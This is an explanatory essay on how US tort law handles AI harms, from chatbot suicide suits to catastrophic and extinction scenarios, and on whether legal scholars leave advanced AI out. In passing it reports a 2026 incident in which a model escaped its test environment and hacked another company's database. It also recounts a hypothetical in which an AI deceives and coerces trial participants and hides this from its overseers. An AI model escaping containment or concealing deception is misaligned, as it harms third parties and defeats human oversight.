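# How AI liability law treats speculative long-term risk scenarios

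## What does liability law do, and which AI scenarios count as speculative?

Liability law is the set of rules courts use to decide who pays when one party injures another. In the United States, most claims about injuries from artificial intelligence fall under tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract. The injured person (the plaintiff) sues whoever she holds responsible (the defendant), and if the court agrees with her, it orders the defendant to pay. Judges make most of this law case by case, each state has its own version, and legislatures can change it by statute. Tort law covers new technologies by default, so people could sue AI companies before any legislature had passed a law about AI.

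Tort law assigns liability after harm occurs, while ex ante regulation imposes duties such as testing, disclosure or licensing beforehand. The United States has little ex ante regulation of AI, so it relies heavily on tort law. Lawyers who write about AI liability have mostly considered driverless cars and medical software, but some of the people who build AI expect systems that outperform humans at nearly everything, and some of them fear losing control of those systems. A speculative long-term scenario is a harm from AI more capable than today's systems, with a probability that nobody can estimate from past cases. Examples include loss of human control and human extinction. People disagree about whether those who design liability rules should plan for such harms or leave them out.

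### An ordinary claim

A man asks a chatbot whether a mushroom he picked is edible. The chatbot says yes, and he eats the mushroom and spends a week in the hospital. Ketan Ramakrishnan works through a similar case in the 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, which defends negligence as the main rule for AI developers. To win a negligence claim against the company that built the model, the man must prove duty, breach, causation and damages.

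Duty is usually easy to establish, because American law puts everyone under a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they are customers. But judges make some exceptions on policy grounds. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), which the chatbot company's lawyers would certainly cite, a federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher of an encyclopedia liable for dangerously wrong information about mushrooms, partly out of concern for free speech.

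Breach means that the company took less care than it should have. Under California's standard instruction, jurors decide "how a reasonably careful person would have acted" in the defendant's situation, with little further guidance. In practice, the two sides would argue about what the company did before release, such as whether it tested the model on poisonous species, and about whether its competitors run such tests. Courts treat a failure to follow the industry's own safety standards as strong evidence of breach.

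Causation is hard to prove because the man must connect his injury to the company's carelessness, not just to the chatbot. If the company was at fault for skipping a round of safety tests, he has to show that the tests would have prevented his injury, for example because the company would have found and fixed the flaw. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro who wants strict liability for AI developers, expects this requirement to defeat many claims, since nobody can trace a bad answer through the inner workings of a model. Ramakrishnan thinks this worry is overstated. Judges have often relaxed the proof of causation when the ordinary standard would shut out a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. For instance, when a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, some courts presume that the victim would have heeded a proper warning.

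The last step in a liability claim is deciding damages. Compensatory damages are meant to return the injured person to their position before the harm, and they cover medical bills, lost wages and pain. The jury sets the amount, and it has no formula for pain. Most claims settle before this stage, and those that go to judgment can take years, so courts produce new precedent slowly.

### The other liability rules

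The rules described so far concern negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Strict liability does not require a breach, so the defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it took every reasonable precaution. One form of strict liability covers abnormally dangerous activities, which are uncommon and remain highly risky even when done carefully, such as storing explosives in a populated area. Answering questions about mushrooms would not qualify. Building the most powerful AI models "could conceivably" qualify, according to van der Merwe and colleagues, but they add that courts rarely recognize new abnormally dangerous activities and typically don't apply this rule to the manufacturer of a dangerous object once the object has left its possession. Common activities are also hard to classify as abnormally dangerous, and more companies learn to build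 such models every year.

Products liability holds makers and sellers responsible for harm caused by defective products. The defect can lie in how a single item was made, in the design of the whole line, or in the warnings. This liability is only partly strict, though people often describe it as strict, because many courts judge a design by weighing its risks against its benefits, which is close to a negligence test. The man with the mushroom would argue that the chatbot's design was defective, and the company would reply that software is a service, not a product. Courts have not settled the question, though a federal trial court in Florida treated a chatbot as a product in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025).

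Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's tort, as an employer pays when a delivery driver runs someone over on the job. Several scholars would extend this to AI, treating the system as the employee. The court would then ask whether the chatbot behaved unreasonably. Ramakrishnan uses the mushroom case to show why that question is odd. Suppose the model took its answer from a database the developer had attached. Relying on the database may have been reasonable, but it would be absurd if that excused the developer for supplying bad information.

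Punitive damages are money that juries award on top of compensation for the victim's loss, to punish or deter. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a 2024 podcast interview, Weil says they require malice or recklessness, not just carelessness, and that the Constitution limits how far they may exceed compensatory damages. If the chatbot company's own testers had reported that the model confused deadly species with edible ones, and the company had released it anyway, the man would have a reasonable chance of winning punitive damages.

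### What makes a liability rule good

Arguments about these rules repeatedly use three criteria. One is deterrence, meaning whether a rule makes the developer take the right amount of care. In the AXRP interview, Weil gives the example of a driver who must pay for anyone he hits. He will drive carefully, and he will skip the trip if it is not worth the risk. The same logic should apply to a company deciding whether to release a model. But liability can also make a developer too cautious. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer choosing how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses the answer for self-harm, it will train the model to refuse far too often, because it pays for all the harm from bad outcomes but collects only part of the benefit of good ones.

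Liability law is predictable when the parties can know their exposure in advance. Developers of general-purpose AI mostly cannot. There was little if any case law on such companies when van der Merwe and colleagues wrote in 2024, and the first suits have answered few of the open questions. A developer's liability for what a criminal does with its model depends largely on whether the misuse was foreseeable, a concept van der Merwe and colleagues describe as "somewhat nebulous and pliable". They also point to gun manufacturers, whose liability for mass shootings differs a good deal from state to state. AI developers' liability could vary in the same way.

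Fairness requires that the loss fall on the right person and that the law treat like victims alike. Current law does poorly on the second requirement. Suppose a careless company's chatbot gives advice that poisons one person, and its automated sales agent cheats another out of her savings. The first victim can sue in negligence, but the second probably cannot, because negligence law protects against purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan calls this a "remedial black hole" and wants courts to close it.

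He nevertheless gives fairness a small part in his argument. When the risk is something like a biological catastrophe, he reasons, preventing the harm plausibly matters so much more than justice between two litigants that the latter no longer counts. That seems right for catastrophes but much less obviously right for the poisoned man and the defrauded woman, and a rule written for catastrophes may govern their cases too.

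### From today's lawsuits to extinction

Courts are already hearing cases about the least speculative scenarios, such as suicides that families attribute to chatbots. Ordinary tort law covers these cases, and the arguments are about proof and which rule fits best.

The next scenario is catastrophic harm from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Catastrophic here means mass deaths or many billions of dollars in damage. The cause could be misuse, such as a terrorist using a model to help make a pathogen, or malfunction, such as a model attacking critical infrastructure on its own. Nobody is known to have carried out a biological attack with AI assistance. However, Ramakrishnan cites OpenAI's February 2025 report that its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and its June 2026 report that one model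 had reached that point.

Loss of control and extinction are even more speculative. They are hard for liability law to address, partly because nobody knows how likely they are and partly because a lawsuit requires a plaintiff and a working court. In the AXRP interview, Weil calls such harms "practically non-compensable". His category also includes any disaster that would stop the legal system from functioning, and any that would leave the courts standing but cause damages no company or insurer could pay, such as a million deaths. So some catastrophes that are quite easy to imagine with near-term systems pose the same problem for tort law as extinction.

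Treating AI systems as legal actors is a separate matter because it concerns who is liable for harm of any size. Today a victim needs a human or corporate defendant, but that would change if legislatures gave AI systems their own legal duties or property from which to pay. Some parts of this idea are less exotic than it sounds. Ramakrishnan sees no conceptual difficulty in saying that an AI agent that pursues goals has intentions in the sense tort law needs, whether or not it is conscious. On this view, a court could recognize an agent's hiring of a hitman as the equivalent of an intentional tort.

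Which scenarios count as speculative changes over time. In May 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues illustrated developer liability with a hypothetical case in which researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and spreads to millions of machines. Ramakrishnan recounts that in July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked into another company's database. The escape, the part of the hypothetical that sounded most like fiction, had happened within a little over two years, although the real intrusion did not involve a worm spreading to millions of machines.

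Measured capability has also risen quickly. Performance on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified went from 60 percent to nearly 100 percent of the human baseline in one year, according to Stanford's AI Index for 2026, which Ramakrishnan quotes. That figure probably overstates the gain, because OpenAI audited the benchmark and reported in February 2026 that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. Even so, autonomous hacking, which an author might have ruled out as science fiction in 2023, has since occurred.

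Extinction, by contrast, will stay speculative however capable AI systems become, because there can never be past cases from which to estimate its frequency. Near misses are the best evidence anyone will get.

### Three ways of leaving a scenario out

Exclusion means leaving speculative scenarios outside the scope of an analysis or a rule, whether deliberately or not. It probably happens most often by omission. For example, an article on AI torts that discusses only driverless cars excludes loss of control without mentioning it. Ramakrishnan observes that most scholarship on AI liability has dealt with narrow models, which can steer a car or diagnose a disease but not both.

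An explicit scope statement is more candid. Van der Merwe and colleagues, for example, say they will cover developers and leave users, cloud providers and chip manufacturers to future work. They do not exclude advanced AI, which is their subject, but an author could exclude superintelligent systems in the same way by adding them to such a list.

In the remaining form, the rule's own terms exclude the harm. Products liability applies only to products that someone has sold or otherwise distributed. If a company keeps a model for its own use and the model escapes and does damage, the victims have no products liability claim, however defective the model was. They would have to sue for negligence. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers that publishes influential summaries of the common law, set out the requirement of a sale or distribution in 1998, long before such models existed.

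Victims lose no legal protection when scholars don't write about a scenario, since the general duty of care still applies, but judges will have less to draw on when a case arrives. A statement limiting an article's scope doesn't harm victims either, though the same sentence in a statute could deprive them of a remedy. A structural gap lasts until a court or legislature changes the rule, even if everyone involved regrets it.

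## Do legal scholars and law reformers leave advanced AI out?

Many legal scholars and law reformers leave out advanced AI, but few say so. They rarely consider the most speculative scenarios and then deliberately exclude them. A small group of scholars has addressed catastrophic harm directly, mostly since 2024.

An AI system's capability is separate from the size of the harm it causes, and legal scholars and law reformers often restrict one and leave the other open. A suit over one teenager's suicide can involve a highly capable general-purpose model. A fault in the software of a million identical cars could kill thousands of people, although that software can only drive.

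### Cars, medical devices and libel

Ramakrishnan contrasts foundation models with the single-domain models that most scholars have studied. A foundation model learns from much of the text on the internet, and the same model can then write software, help with research and deal with customers.

His evidence about the scholarship is a footnote of examples, including Mark Geistfeld (2017) and Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin (2019) on self-driving cars, Charlotte Tschider (2021) and Catherine Sharkey (2024) on medical devices, and Jane Bambauer (2017) on automated diagnosis. Tort scholars who wrote about foundation models tended to focus on speech, such as whether a developer is liable when its chatbot invents a libel. The three articles he cites on this all appeared in the 2023 volume of one journal. He names two exceptions, Weil and Renee Henson. Henson's *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer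 of Worlds* (2024) defends strict liability for some AI harms.

A footnote like this cannot establish a proportion, and law professors have an incentive to find gaps that their own articles fill. Abraham and Sharkey present *Untangling AI Liability* (2026) as the first full consideration of what tort law can do about AI harms. Still, nobody seems to dispute the observation about narrow models, and European writers on AI and tort use much the same examples: misdiagnosis, self-driving cars and robot surgeons.

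Publication dates explain much of the omission. Most of the articles on cars and medical devices came out before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when there was no widely used general-purpose system to write about. But tort scholars sometimes analyze harms before they occur. Geistfeld published his roadmap for autonomous vehicles the year before an automated test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and Curtis Karnow wrote about liability for "distributed artificial intelligences" in 1996. The driverless-car accidents that scholars anticipated resembled familiar ones, with a manufacturer, a product and an injured person, which probably made them easier to analyze than harm from an AI system that nobody has sold and nobody controls.

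The same literature contained little discussion of negligence, the rule most likely to govern such a system. Ramakrishnan quotes Andrew Selbst, who wrote in 2020 that scholars of AI and tort law had "mostly set aside discussions of negligence". They preferred to argue for strict liability, products liability or vicarious liability.

### The chatbot suits

Since 2025, lawsuits have led scholars to pay more attention to foundation models. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over her teenage son's suicide, and a federal trial court in Florida refused to dismiss her case. Ramakrishnan cites a Bloomberg Law report from January 2026 that Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle the case and four related suits filed in Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York.

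*Raine v. OpenAI*, which a family filed in a California court in August 2025, also concerns a young user's suicide. Plaintiffs filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California courts on a single day that November. In December a bank acting for the estate of a woman killed by her son sued the company, alleging that its chatbot had validated his delusion that she was conspiring to kill him.

Legislators have responded to the same events. Ramakrishnan finds that recent state and federal proposals on AI liability are mostly aimed at harms like chatbot-induced suicide. A Florida bill, for example, would let minors and their guardians sue the operators of companion chatbots for up to $10,000 per violation. That amount makes sense for a company that mistreats individual users but would be irrelevant to a pandemic.

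The suits have brought the most capable models into tort law, but each involves only a few victims. They could still matter for larger harms. If an appeals court decides that a chatbot is a product, or that its developer should have foreseen what a disturbed user would do, lawyers will cite that decision if a similar model later causes a disaster. But the *Garcia* settlement ends the best-known case without an appellate ruling on either point.

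### The American Law Institute

The American Law Institute is preparing principles on civil liability for AI. Its Council approved the project in October 2024, with Geistfeld leading the drafting as Reporter. The Institute usually restates case law, but Geistfeld said there was not yet enough to restate. Its "Principles" mainly advise legislatures, agencies and private organizations, but they can also address courts when an area of law is very new, so what the drafters include could influence both statutes and judgments.

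The American Law Institute's *ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) announces a project on physical harm, meaning bodily injury and property damage. The Institute gives an administrative reason for this scope. Copyright infringement, defamation and privacy raise their own doctrinal questions, and the Institute has other projects on them. It promises to consider later "whether a more comprehensive approach might be necessary".

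The project's limit to physical harm concerns the type of injury, regardless of how capable the AI system is, so it does not leave out advanced AI. If a terrorist used a model to design a pathogen, the deaths would be bodily injuries and would fall within the project. So would the damage if a model escaped and wrecked a power station. The limit does more to exclude ordinary victims of today's systems, such as a consumer defrauded by an automated sales agent or a child distressed because a chatbot talked to her sexually, since neither has suffered physical harm.

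Some speculative scenarios fall outside the limit. If people gradually handed so many decisions to AI systems that they lost control of their governments, there might be no bodily injury or property damage. It would be hard to identify a tort in that case, whatever the Institute decided.

The scope statement does not mention catastrophic harm or loss of control, but there are some signs that the drafters will not ignore advanced systems. Geistfeld's list of features that will raise hard questions includes the general-purpose nature of many AI systems and their increasing autonomy, and both fit frontier models better than they fit a diagnostic tool. The American Law Institute's project page for *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* now lists Ramakrishnan as a second Reporter. It also links to an article about AI agents as competent as human experts at computer-based tasks, though the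 Institute does not necessarily endorse what it posts there. The project has postponed some injuries but has not excluded advanced AI.

### British Columbia's forecast

The British Columbia Law Institute came closer to expressly excluding advanced AI. Its committee of lawyers, engineers and a physician started work in late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT's release, and finished in April 2024. Early in the institute's *Report on Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2024), the committee distinguishes general AI, which could perform the full range of human mental tasks, from narrow AI, which performs specific tasks in a particular domain. The committee writes that all AI is narrow at present and "is likely to remain narrow well into the future".

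The committee cites no source for this forecast. Just before it, the committee notes, citing a 2016 survey, that experts disagree enormously about when or whether general AI will arrive. That disagreement hardly supports a confident forecast in either direction.

The committee also uses "narrow" much more broadly than Ramakrishnan does. It applies the word even to "a generic tool that can be used in a range of applications", which seems to include ChatGPT. The committee does discuss foundation models, although a comparison of the two works could suggest otherwise. It covers ChatGPT and describes how GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model for generating text, learned to play decent chess from the records of 2.4 million games.

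The committee did not use its forecast to limit its scope. Its scope note includes every technique, from rules written by programmers to machine learning. Its working definition of AI would easily cover a superintelligent system, because it includes technology designed to enable decisions "beyond the capabilities of unaided human intelligence". The committee worded the definition broadly so that it would stay relevant as the technology changed.

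Most of the recommendations would fit such a system too. One of them would allow a court to infer that a defendant's carelessness caused the harm if three conditions hold:

- The output of an AI system caused the harm.
- The evidence shows neither reasonable care nor an explanation of the system's behavior consistent with reasonable care.
- Features of the system, such as its opacity, make it unreasonable to expect the plaintiff to point to a specific mistake by a specific defendant.

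None of these conditions depends on how capable the system is. The committee says the European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive was similarly meant to put claimants and defendants on a more equal footing in cases about fault. The committee also wants courts to treat unpredictable behavior as a known risk that can give rise to unknown risks, which would help victims of unprecedented accidents more than victims of familiar ones.

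The recommendation on developers' liability may contain an unintended gap. It would adapt the principles of product liability, under which a Canadian manufacturer owes a duty to everyone its product might affect once the product is on the market. A model that escapes during testing is not yet on the market. Canadian product liability is a branch of negligence, so a judge could probably extend the duty fairly easily. But a legislature that copied the principle too literally would exclude the victims of such an escape.

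The committee's examples show what kinds of AI it had in mind. Greg Blue (2024), who managed the project, begins *Release of Report on Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* with a robot waiter, a driverless taxi and a libelous chatbot. He then discusses false arrests after facial recognition errors, a biased system for screening job applicants, and a school system that fired teachers because of an unreliable algorithm. He calls AI "autonomous" when it operates with little or no human direction in real time. An ordinary driverless taxi is autonomous in this sense even if nobody has lost control of it.

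A footnote in the report cites *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, a paper about how highly capable AI systems could come to pursue goals that conflict with human interests. The committee uses it to support a different point, that researchers' understanding of neural networks has not kept pace with what the networks can do. At least some people on the project had evidently come across the literature on loss of control, but the subject does not appear in the report's introduction, summary or scope note.

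### Writers who concentrate on present systems

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, openly excludes existential risk. His *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2017) is a guide for policymakers whose key questions begin with justice, equity and the use of AI in consequential decisions. He does discuss the claim that AI threatens humanity's survival, and Henson cites him as disagreeing with it.

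Calo is blunter in an op-ed for the magazine *Undark*. He writes that giving priority to a "speculative, dystopic risk of annihilation" distracts from protecting vulnerable people and sharing the burdens and benefits of AI fairly. He also suspects that talk of existential threats raises the status of those closest to the technology and steers policymakers toward easier rules for them. Both arguments concern what governments should focus on. Someone could accept them and still want courts to apply the general duty of care to an escaped model, as they would to any other dangerous thing.

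Abraham and Sharkey are harder to classify. They refer in their abstract to "first-generation AI cases involving self-driving cars and chatbots" and argue that conventional tort principles can resolve many of the difficulties in such cases. The word "first-generation" implies that they expect later generations. They introduce these cases with "including", so the list is open and the phrase does not exclude later cases from their framework.

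Their main argument also leaves room for advanced AI. They reject a single rule for all AI and would apply negligence, products liability, strict liability or special legislation depending on the use and the kind of harm. A separate rule for catastrophic harm would fit that approach, whether or not they would support one. Their use of current examples does not by itself mean that they exclude advanced AI.

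### Writers who include catastrophe

Henson opens her article with warnings from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk about human extinction, and Robert Oppenheimer's reaction to the first nuclear explosion. She lists four outcomes that some futurists fear: people could use AI to make weapons, AI-generated misinformation could destabilize society, a few people could use AI to concentrate power, and humans could become helplessly dependent on AI. She writes that these "are not hyperbolic concerns".

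Henson then tests her legal argument on a much more mundane example, a widely used program that analyzes patient data to choose who receives extra medical care, and that favored White patients over Black ones. She goes through the six factors that American courts use to identify an abnormally dangerous activity, such as how likely serious harm is and whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk, and concludes that the program may qualify.

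The program is narrow, so the discussion shows little about how the six factors would apply to a frontier model. Henson also limits her proposal, in a footnote, to injuries to persons, land or personal property. Of the four catastrophic outcomes she gives as reasons for reform, only the use of AI to make weapons clearly meets that condition. Misinformation, concentrated power and dependence on machines could do enormous damage without causing an injury that her rule covers.

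In *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), a primer from the research organization RAND, Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey focus on large-scale harm. They include both harm that a model causes and harm that someone uses a model to cause, and they set no upper limit on how capable the AI may be. They expect tort suits over AI to become more significant if systems grow more autonomous or easier to misuse. They also warn that a large enough disaster could bring suits in many states under different rules and bankrupt the developer.

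The RAND primer treats public discussion of a risk of misuse as evidence that the misuse was foreseeable. Writing about a scenario therefore makes it slightly easier for future victims to sue, while scholars' silence gives a defendant a better chance of arguing that the misuse was unforeseeable. One scholar's silence will hardly matter, though, when AI companies themselves publish warnings about the same risk.

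Matthew Scherer proposed in 2016 that strict liability should ordinarily apply to AI that a specialized agency has not certified as safe. As Ramakrishnan summarizes the proposal, liability would depend on certification, so it would cover an uncertified superintelligent system as readily as an uncertified car. Weil goes further and designs his rules around the worst cases. His *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, which already attract strict liability. In a forum post, *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he argues that the rules should change in advance because no one could sue after extinction.

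Two other recent works explicitly include loss of control. One of them, *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), deals with companies that develop frontier models. Its introduction warns that an advanced system could escape control to pursue its own goals, and that thieves could use a stolen model to speed up work on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Both dangers can arise during development, before a company has sold anything.

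Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked 24 American experts which measures looked most promising for preventing such harms. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing how the others responded. The study covered cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. The experts work on AI technology and policy, so the study is better evidence of that community's concerns than of what tort lawyers study.

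Ramakrishnan's article also covers advanced AI. He expects foundation models to act as agents and match or exceed human abilities in many domains, and he thinks a pause in progress would probably be temporary. He still relies mainly on negligence, which shows that an author can include advanced AI without proposing an exotic law for it.

### How often is the exclusion express?

| Text | What it covers | How it treats advanced AI | Reason for any limit |
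|---|---|---|---|
| American Law Institute | Bodily injury and property damage from AI | Silent on catastrophe; limits the type of injury and postpones broader questions | Other projects cover other injuries |
| British Columbia Law Institute | Tort liability for AI of every technical kind | Forecasts that AI will stay narrow, but sets no limit on capability | None beyond the forecast |
| Calo | AI policy in general | Expressly gives existential risk low priority | It distracts from present harms |
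| Abraham and Sharkey | Tort law for AI, including "first-generation" cases | Leaves later generations open | None |
| Henson | Strict liability for some AI injuries | Includes catastrophe as a motive; tests a present-day tool | Her rule fits only some activities and injuries |
| RAND primer | U.S. tort liability for large-scale AI harm | Includes it | No limit on capability |
| Weil | Liability for frontier AI | Includes it, up to extinction | No limit on capability |
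| Ramakrishnan | Tort liability for foundation models | Includes it, with biological catastrophe | No limit on capability |
| *Catastrophic Liability* | Frontier AI development | Includes escape from control | No limit on capability |
| Romanosky and colleagues | Measures against catastrophic AI harm | Includes loss of human control | Studies only catastrophic harm |

Only Calo expressly sets existential risk aside, and he does so in discussing AI policy generally. The British Columbia committee comes closest to doing the same, but it only made a forecast and didn't write it into its scope. If the articles on cars and medical devices that Ramakrishnan cites are included, advanced AI is clearly more often left unmentioned than expressly excluded.

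The table lists selected texts, so it does not show how common each view is. Half of its rows go to authors who include catastrophic harm without reservation, a far larger share than they have in the law reviews, because a search for work on catastrophic liability finds the people who write about it. The table also makes this group look larger than it is. Ramakrishnan wrote one of the works and co-wrote another, wrote about frontier AI with van der Merwe and colleagues in 2024, and is now helping to draft the American Law Institute's principles. A proper count would have to sample the law reviews and add the main European texts, such as the 2019 report of the European Commission's expert group and the 2025 discussion paper of the Law Commission of England and Wales.

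Even a proper count would not explain why scholars leave advanced AI out. A professor who writes only about driverless cars may think superintelligence is nonsense, or may think ordinary negligence law would handle it well enough, and the article would look the same either way.

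## Are the reasons for leaving advanced AI out good ones?

Scholars who leave advanced AI out rarely say why, but four reasons come up in related debates about AI policy: that nobody can estimate the risk, that the common law should wait for real cases, that talk of extinction draws attention away from present victims, and that preventing catastrophes is a job for regulators. Any of these could justify an author's choice to write about something else, but they are much weaker reasons for a court or legislature to exclude the worst scenarios from a liability rule.

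### Nobody can estimate the risk

Liability rules work best when people know roughly how often an accident happens and what would prevent it. Nobody knows this about loss of control, and experts disagree about whether the systems that could cause it will ever exist. Ramakrishnan reports that some leading researchers and executives expect AI agents to surpass every human in substantially all fields within the decade, though he allows that they may be too optimistic. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) mentions authors who doubt that AI will ever match general human intelligence.

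Estimates of the danger are no firmer. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) mentions a frequently cited survey of machine learning researchers, published in 2018, in which the median respondent gave a 5 percent probability that human-level AI could lead to an outcome such as extinction. That figure is old, and the median doesn't show how widely answers varied. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* concludes that relying heavily on tort law might be premature because norms about AI are still forming and people do not yet fully understand the technology.

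But negligence law has never needed a precise probability. Under one test, named after the American judge Learned Hand, a defendant was careless if they skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage and a round of safety tests costs $100 million. The tests are worth their cost if they reduce the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.01 percentage points. A juror who puts the risk at 5 percent and one who puts it at 0.1 percent should therefore agree that the company ought to have run the tests, as long as both think the tests would have removed at least a tenth of the risk.

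The jurors would disagree about a more expensive precaution. To be justified, a one-year delay of the release costing $10 billion would have to reduce the risk by a full percentage point, which is impossible if the risk was only 0.1 percent to begin with but quite plausible if it was 5 percent. Not knowing the probability therefore matters a great deal for costly precautions but hardly at all for cheap ones. It can also make it hard to tell how well a precaution works. Herbosch (2025) warns in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* that AI's opacity and unpredictability make the Hand test hard to apply even to present systems.

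Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, adds that every program to reduce AI risk depends on an estimate of that risk, even if it is unwritten. A regulator has to make the estimate before anything has gone wrong, while a jury makes it after a particular system has failed, when experts can explain what the failure revealed.

Exempting developers by statute from liability for a certain kind of catastrophe also amounts to an estimate, because developers will then count that catastrophe as zero in their expected legal costs. Almost nobody thinks zero is the right number. A law review article that leaves the catastrophe out doesn't have this effect, because developers still have to guess what a court would do.

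### The common law should wait for cases

Judges usually extend old rules to new facts case by case, and this has often worked well enough that no special law was needed. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, examines the claim that AI needs no special treatment because it is essentially similar to other technologies introduced since the First Industrial Revolution. She observes that AI has yet to displace traditional doctrines such as foreseeability and an employer's liability for its employees. City Journal's *An Old-School Solution to the New Problems of AI* (2026) calls the traditional tort system well equipped to handle AI's new problems.

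Herbosch develops this view at greatest length. He criticizes "technological exceptionalism", the belief that some technologies are so new that they require profound changes in the law. Frank Easterbrook, a federal judge, had compared internet law to a "law of the horse", meaning that general rules about sales and injuries work for horses and would work for the internet too. Many scholars disagreed, and exceptionalism gained ground with the internet. Herbosch accepts that it can help identify problems, but he thinks that it exaggerates them and that fundamental disruption is rare. He says some legal writing on AI treats present systems as if they were as unpredictable as a general intelligence might be.

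His best example is causation. Suppose proper treatment would have given a patient a 40 percent chance of avoiding a $1 million injury, and her doctor carelessly failed to provide it. She cannot prove that the treatment would have prevented the injury. Courts that recognize the "loss of chance" doctrine can still award her $400,000, which is the total harm multiplied by the chance she lost. Herbosch suggests courts could do the same when nobody can tell whether a more careful developer would have prevented an AI system's error.

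This proposal is sensible when applied to a diagnostic tool with a known error rate, but it would be much harder to use after an unprecedented disaster. Doctors know that a treatment works 40 percent of the time because they have given it to many patients, but nobody would know how often a skipped safety test would have prevented a loss of control.

Herbosch restricts *Liability for AI Agents* to existing and foreseeable systems and calls human-level general AI hypothetical. In a footnote, he allows that the claims about unpredictability may hold for such a system. In December 2025 he wrote that "more fundamental reforms may become necessary" if AI continues to advance rapidly. His work supports using familiar rules for today's agents, but it does not show that those rules would suffice for advanced AI, because he left it out of his analysis.

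The case-by-case method also works only if society can recover from the harm in the first case. When the first maker of a dangerous car loses in court, it pays damages, and other manufacturers learn what the law requires. A lawsuit can take decades, according to van der Merwe and colleagues. That delay is tolerable when the harms are individual car crashes, but not when the harm is a pandemic or extinction.

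Smaller failures, which Weil calls "warning shots", could give the courts a chance to act earlier. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces others into taking part and hides this from its overseers. The participants fall ill and sue. The harm is limited, and the lawsuit reveals that the system was pursuing its task in a way nobody wanted. But Weil notes that such a system might have concealed the problem until it could do much more damage, and concedes that liability works poorly if warning shots are unlikely.

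The OpenAI model's escape from its test environment in July 2026 shows that some warnings do arrive. But one incident is weak evidence that every kind of catastrophe would be preceded by a smaller one, and a system good at deception would be the least likely to give such a warning.

The presumption against inventing special rules for AI is still a good one, especially for ordinary injuries. But if the old rules are adequate, courts should apply them to advanced AI too, so the presumption is an odd reason to leave it out. Ramakrishnan shares much of Herbosch's confidence in existing doctrine and uses that doctrine to bring escaped models under negligence law. Weil would rather have legislatures announce the rules early, because developers respond to the liability they expect, even before anyone has won a case.

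### Talk of extinction distracts from present victims

The distraction argument starts from the fact that attention is limited. Identifiable people have already lost money, jobs or privacy because of AI, while the victims of an AI takeover are still hypothetical. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and asked for serious discussion of actual risks. Other critics share Calo's suspicion that such talk serves the industry. Even some experts who consider the long-term question important worry about distraction. In interviews reported in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, participants said that stories about superintelligence may draw attention away from more pressing problems.

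Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether this happens to ordinary readers. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total and registered their hypotheses in advance. One group read five news headlines, with opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines came from real stories, and ChatGPT rewrote them in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ in subject but not tone.

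Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. If the distraction argument is right, people who had read about extinction should have rated the immediate harms lower than the control group did.

| Experiment | Participants | Ratings of immediate harms after extinction headlines, compared with the control group |
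|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 in the United States | Capability up 0.18 on a 5-point scale |
| May 2024 | 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain | Impact down 0.42 and likelihood up 0.36 on 10-point scales; neither significant after correction for multiple tests |
| June 2024 | 4,800 in the United States | Slightly up on every measure; none significant after correction |

Only the fall in perceived impact in the May experiment supports the distraction argument. The fall narrowly missed statistical significance (corrected p = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05), so it would be wrong to ignore it. But Hoes and Gilardi repeated the measurement in June with a larger sample and found a small, statistically insignificant change in the opposite direction.

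The extinction headlines did raise ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by roughly a quarter of a point on the 5-point scale in both February and June. Participants still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

These are good experiments, but they address a narrower question than the critics are asking. A participant can rate every danger highly without having to choose among them. A legislative committee that spends a week on bioweapons cannot spend the same week on chatbots, and a law professor who writes about superintelligence has less time for biased hiring software. The experiments also measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines, and years of news coverage may have a different effect. The evidence supports little more than Hoes's statement, in the University of Zurich's announcement, that discussion of long-term risks is not "automatically"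 at the expense of present ones.

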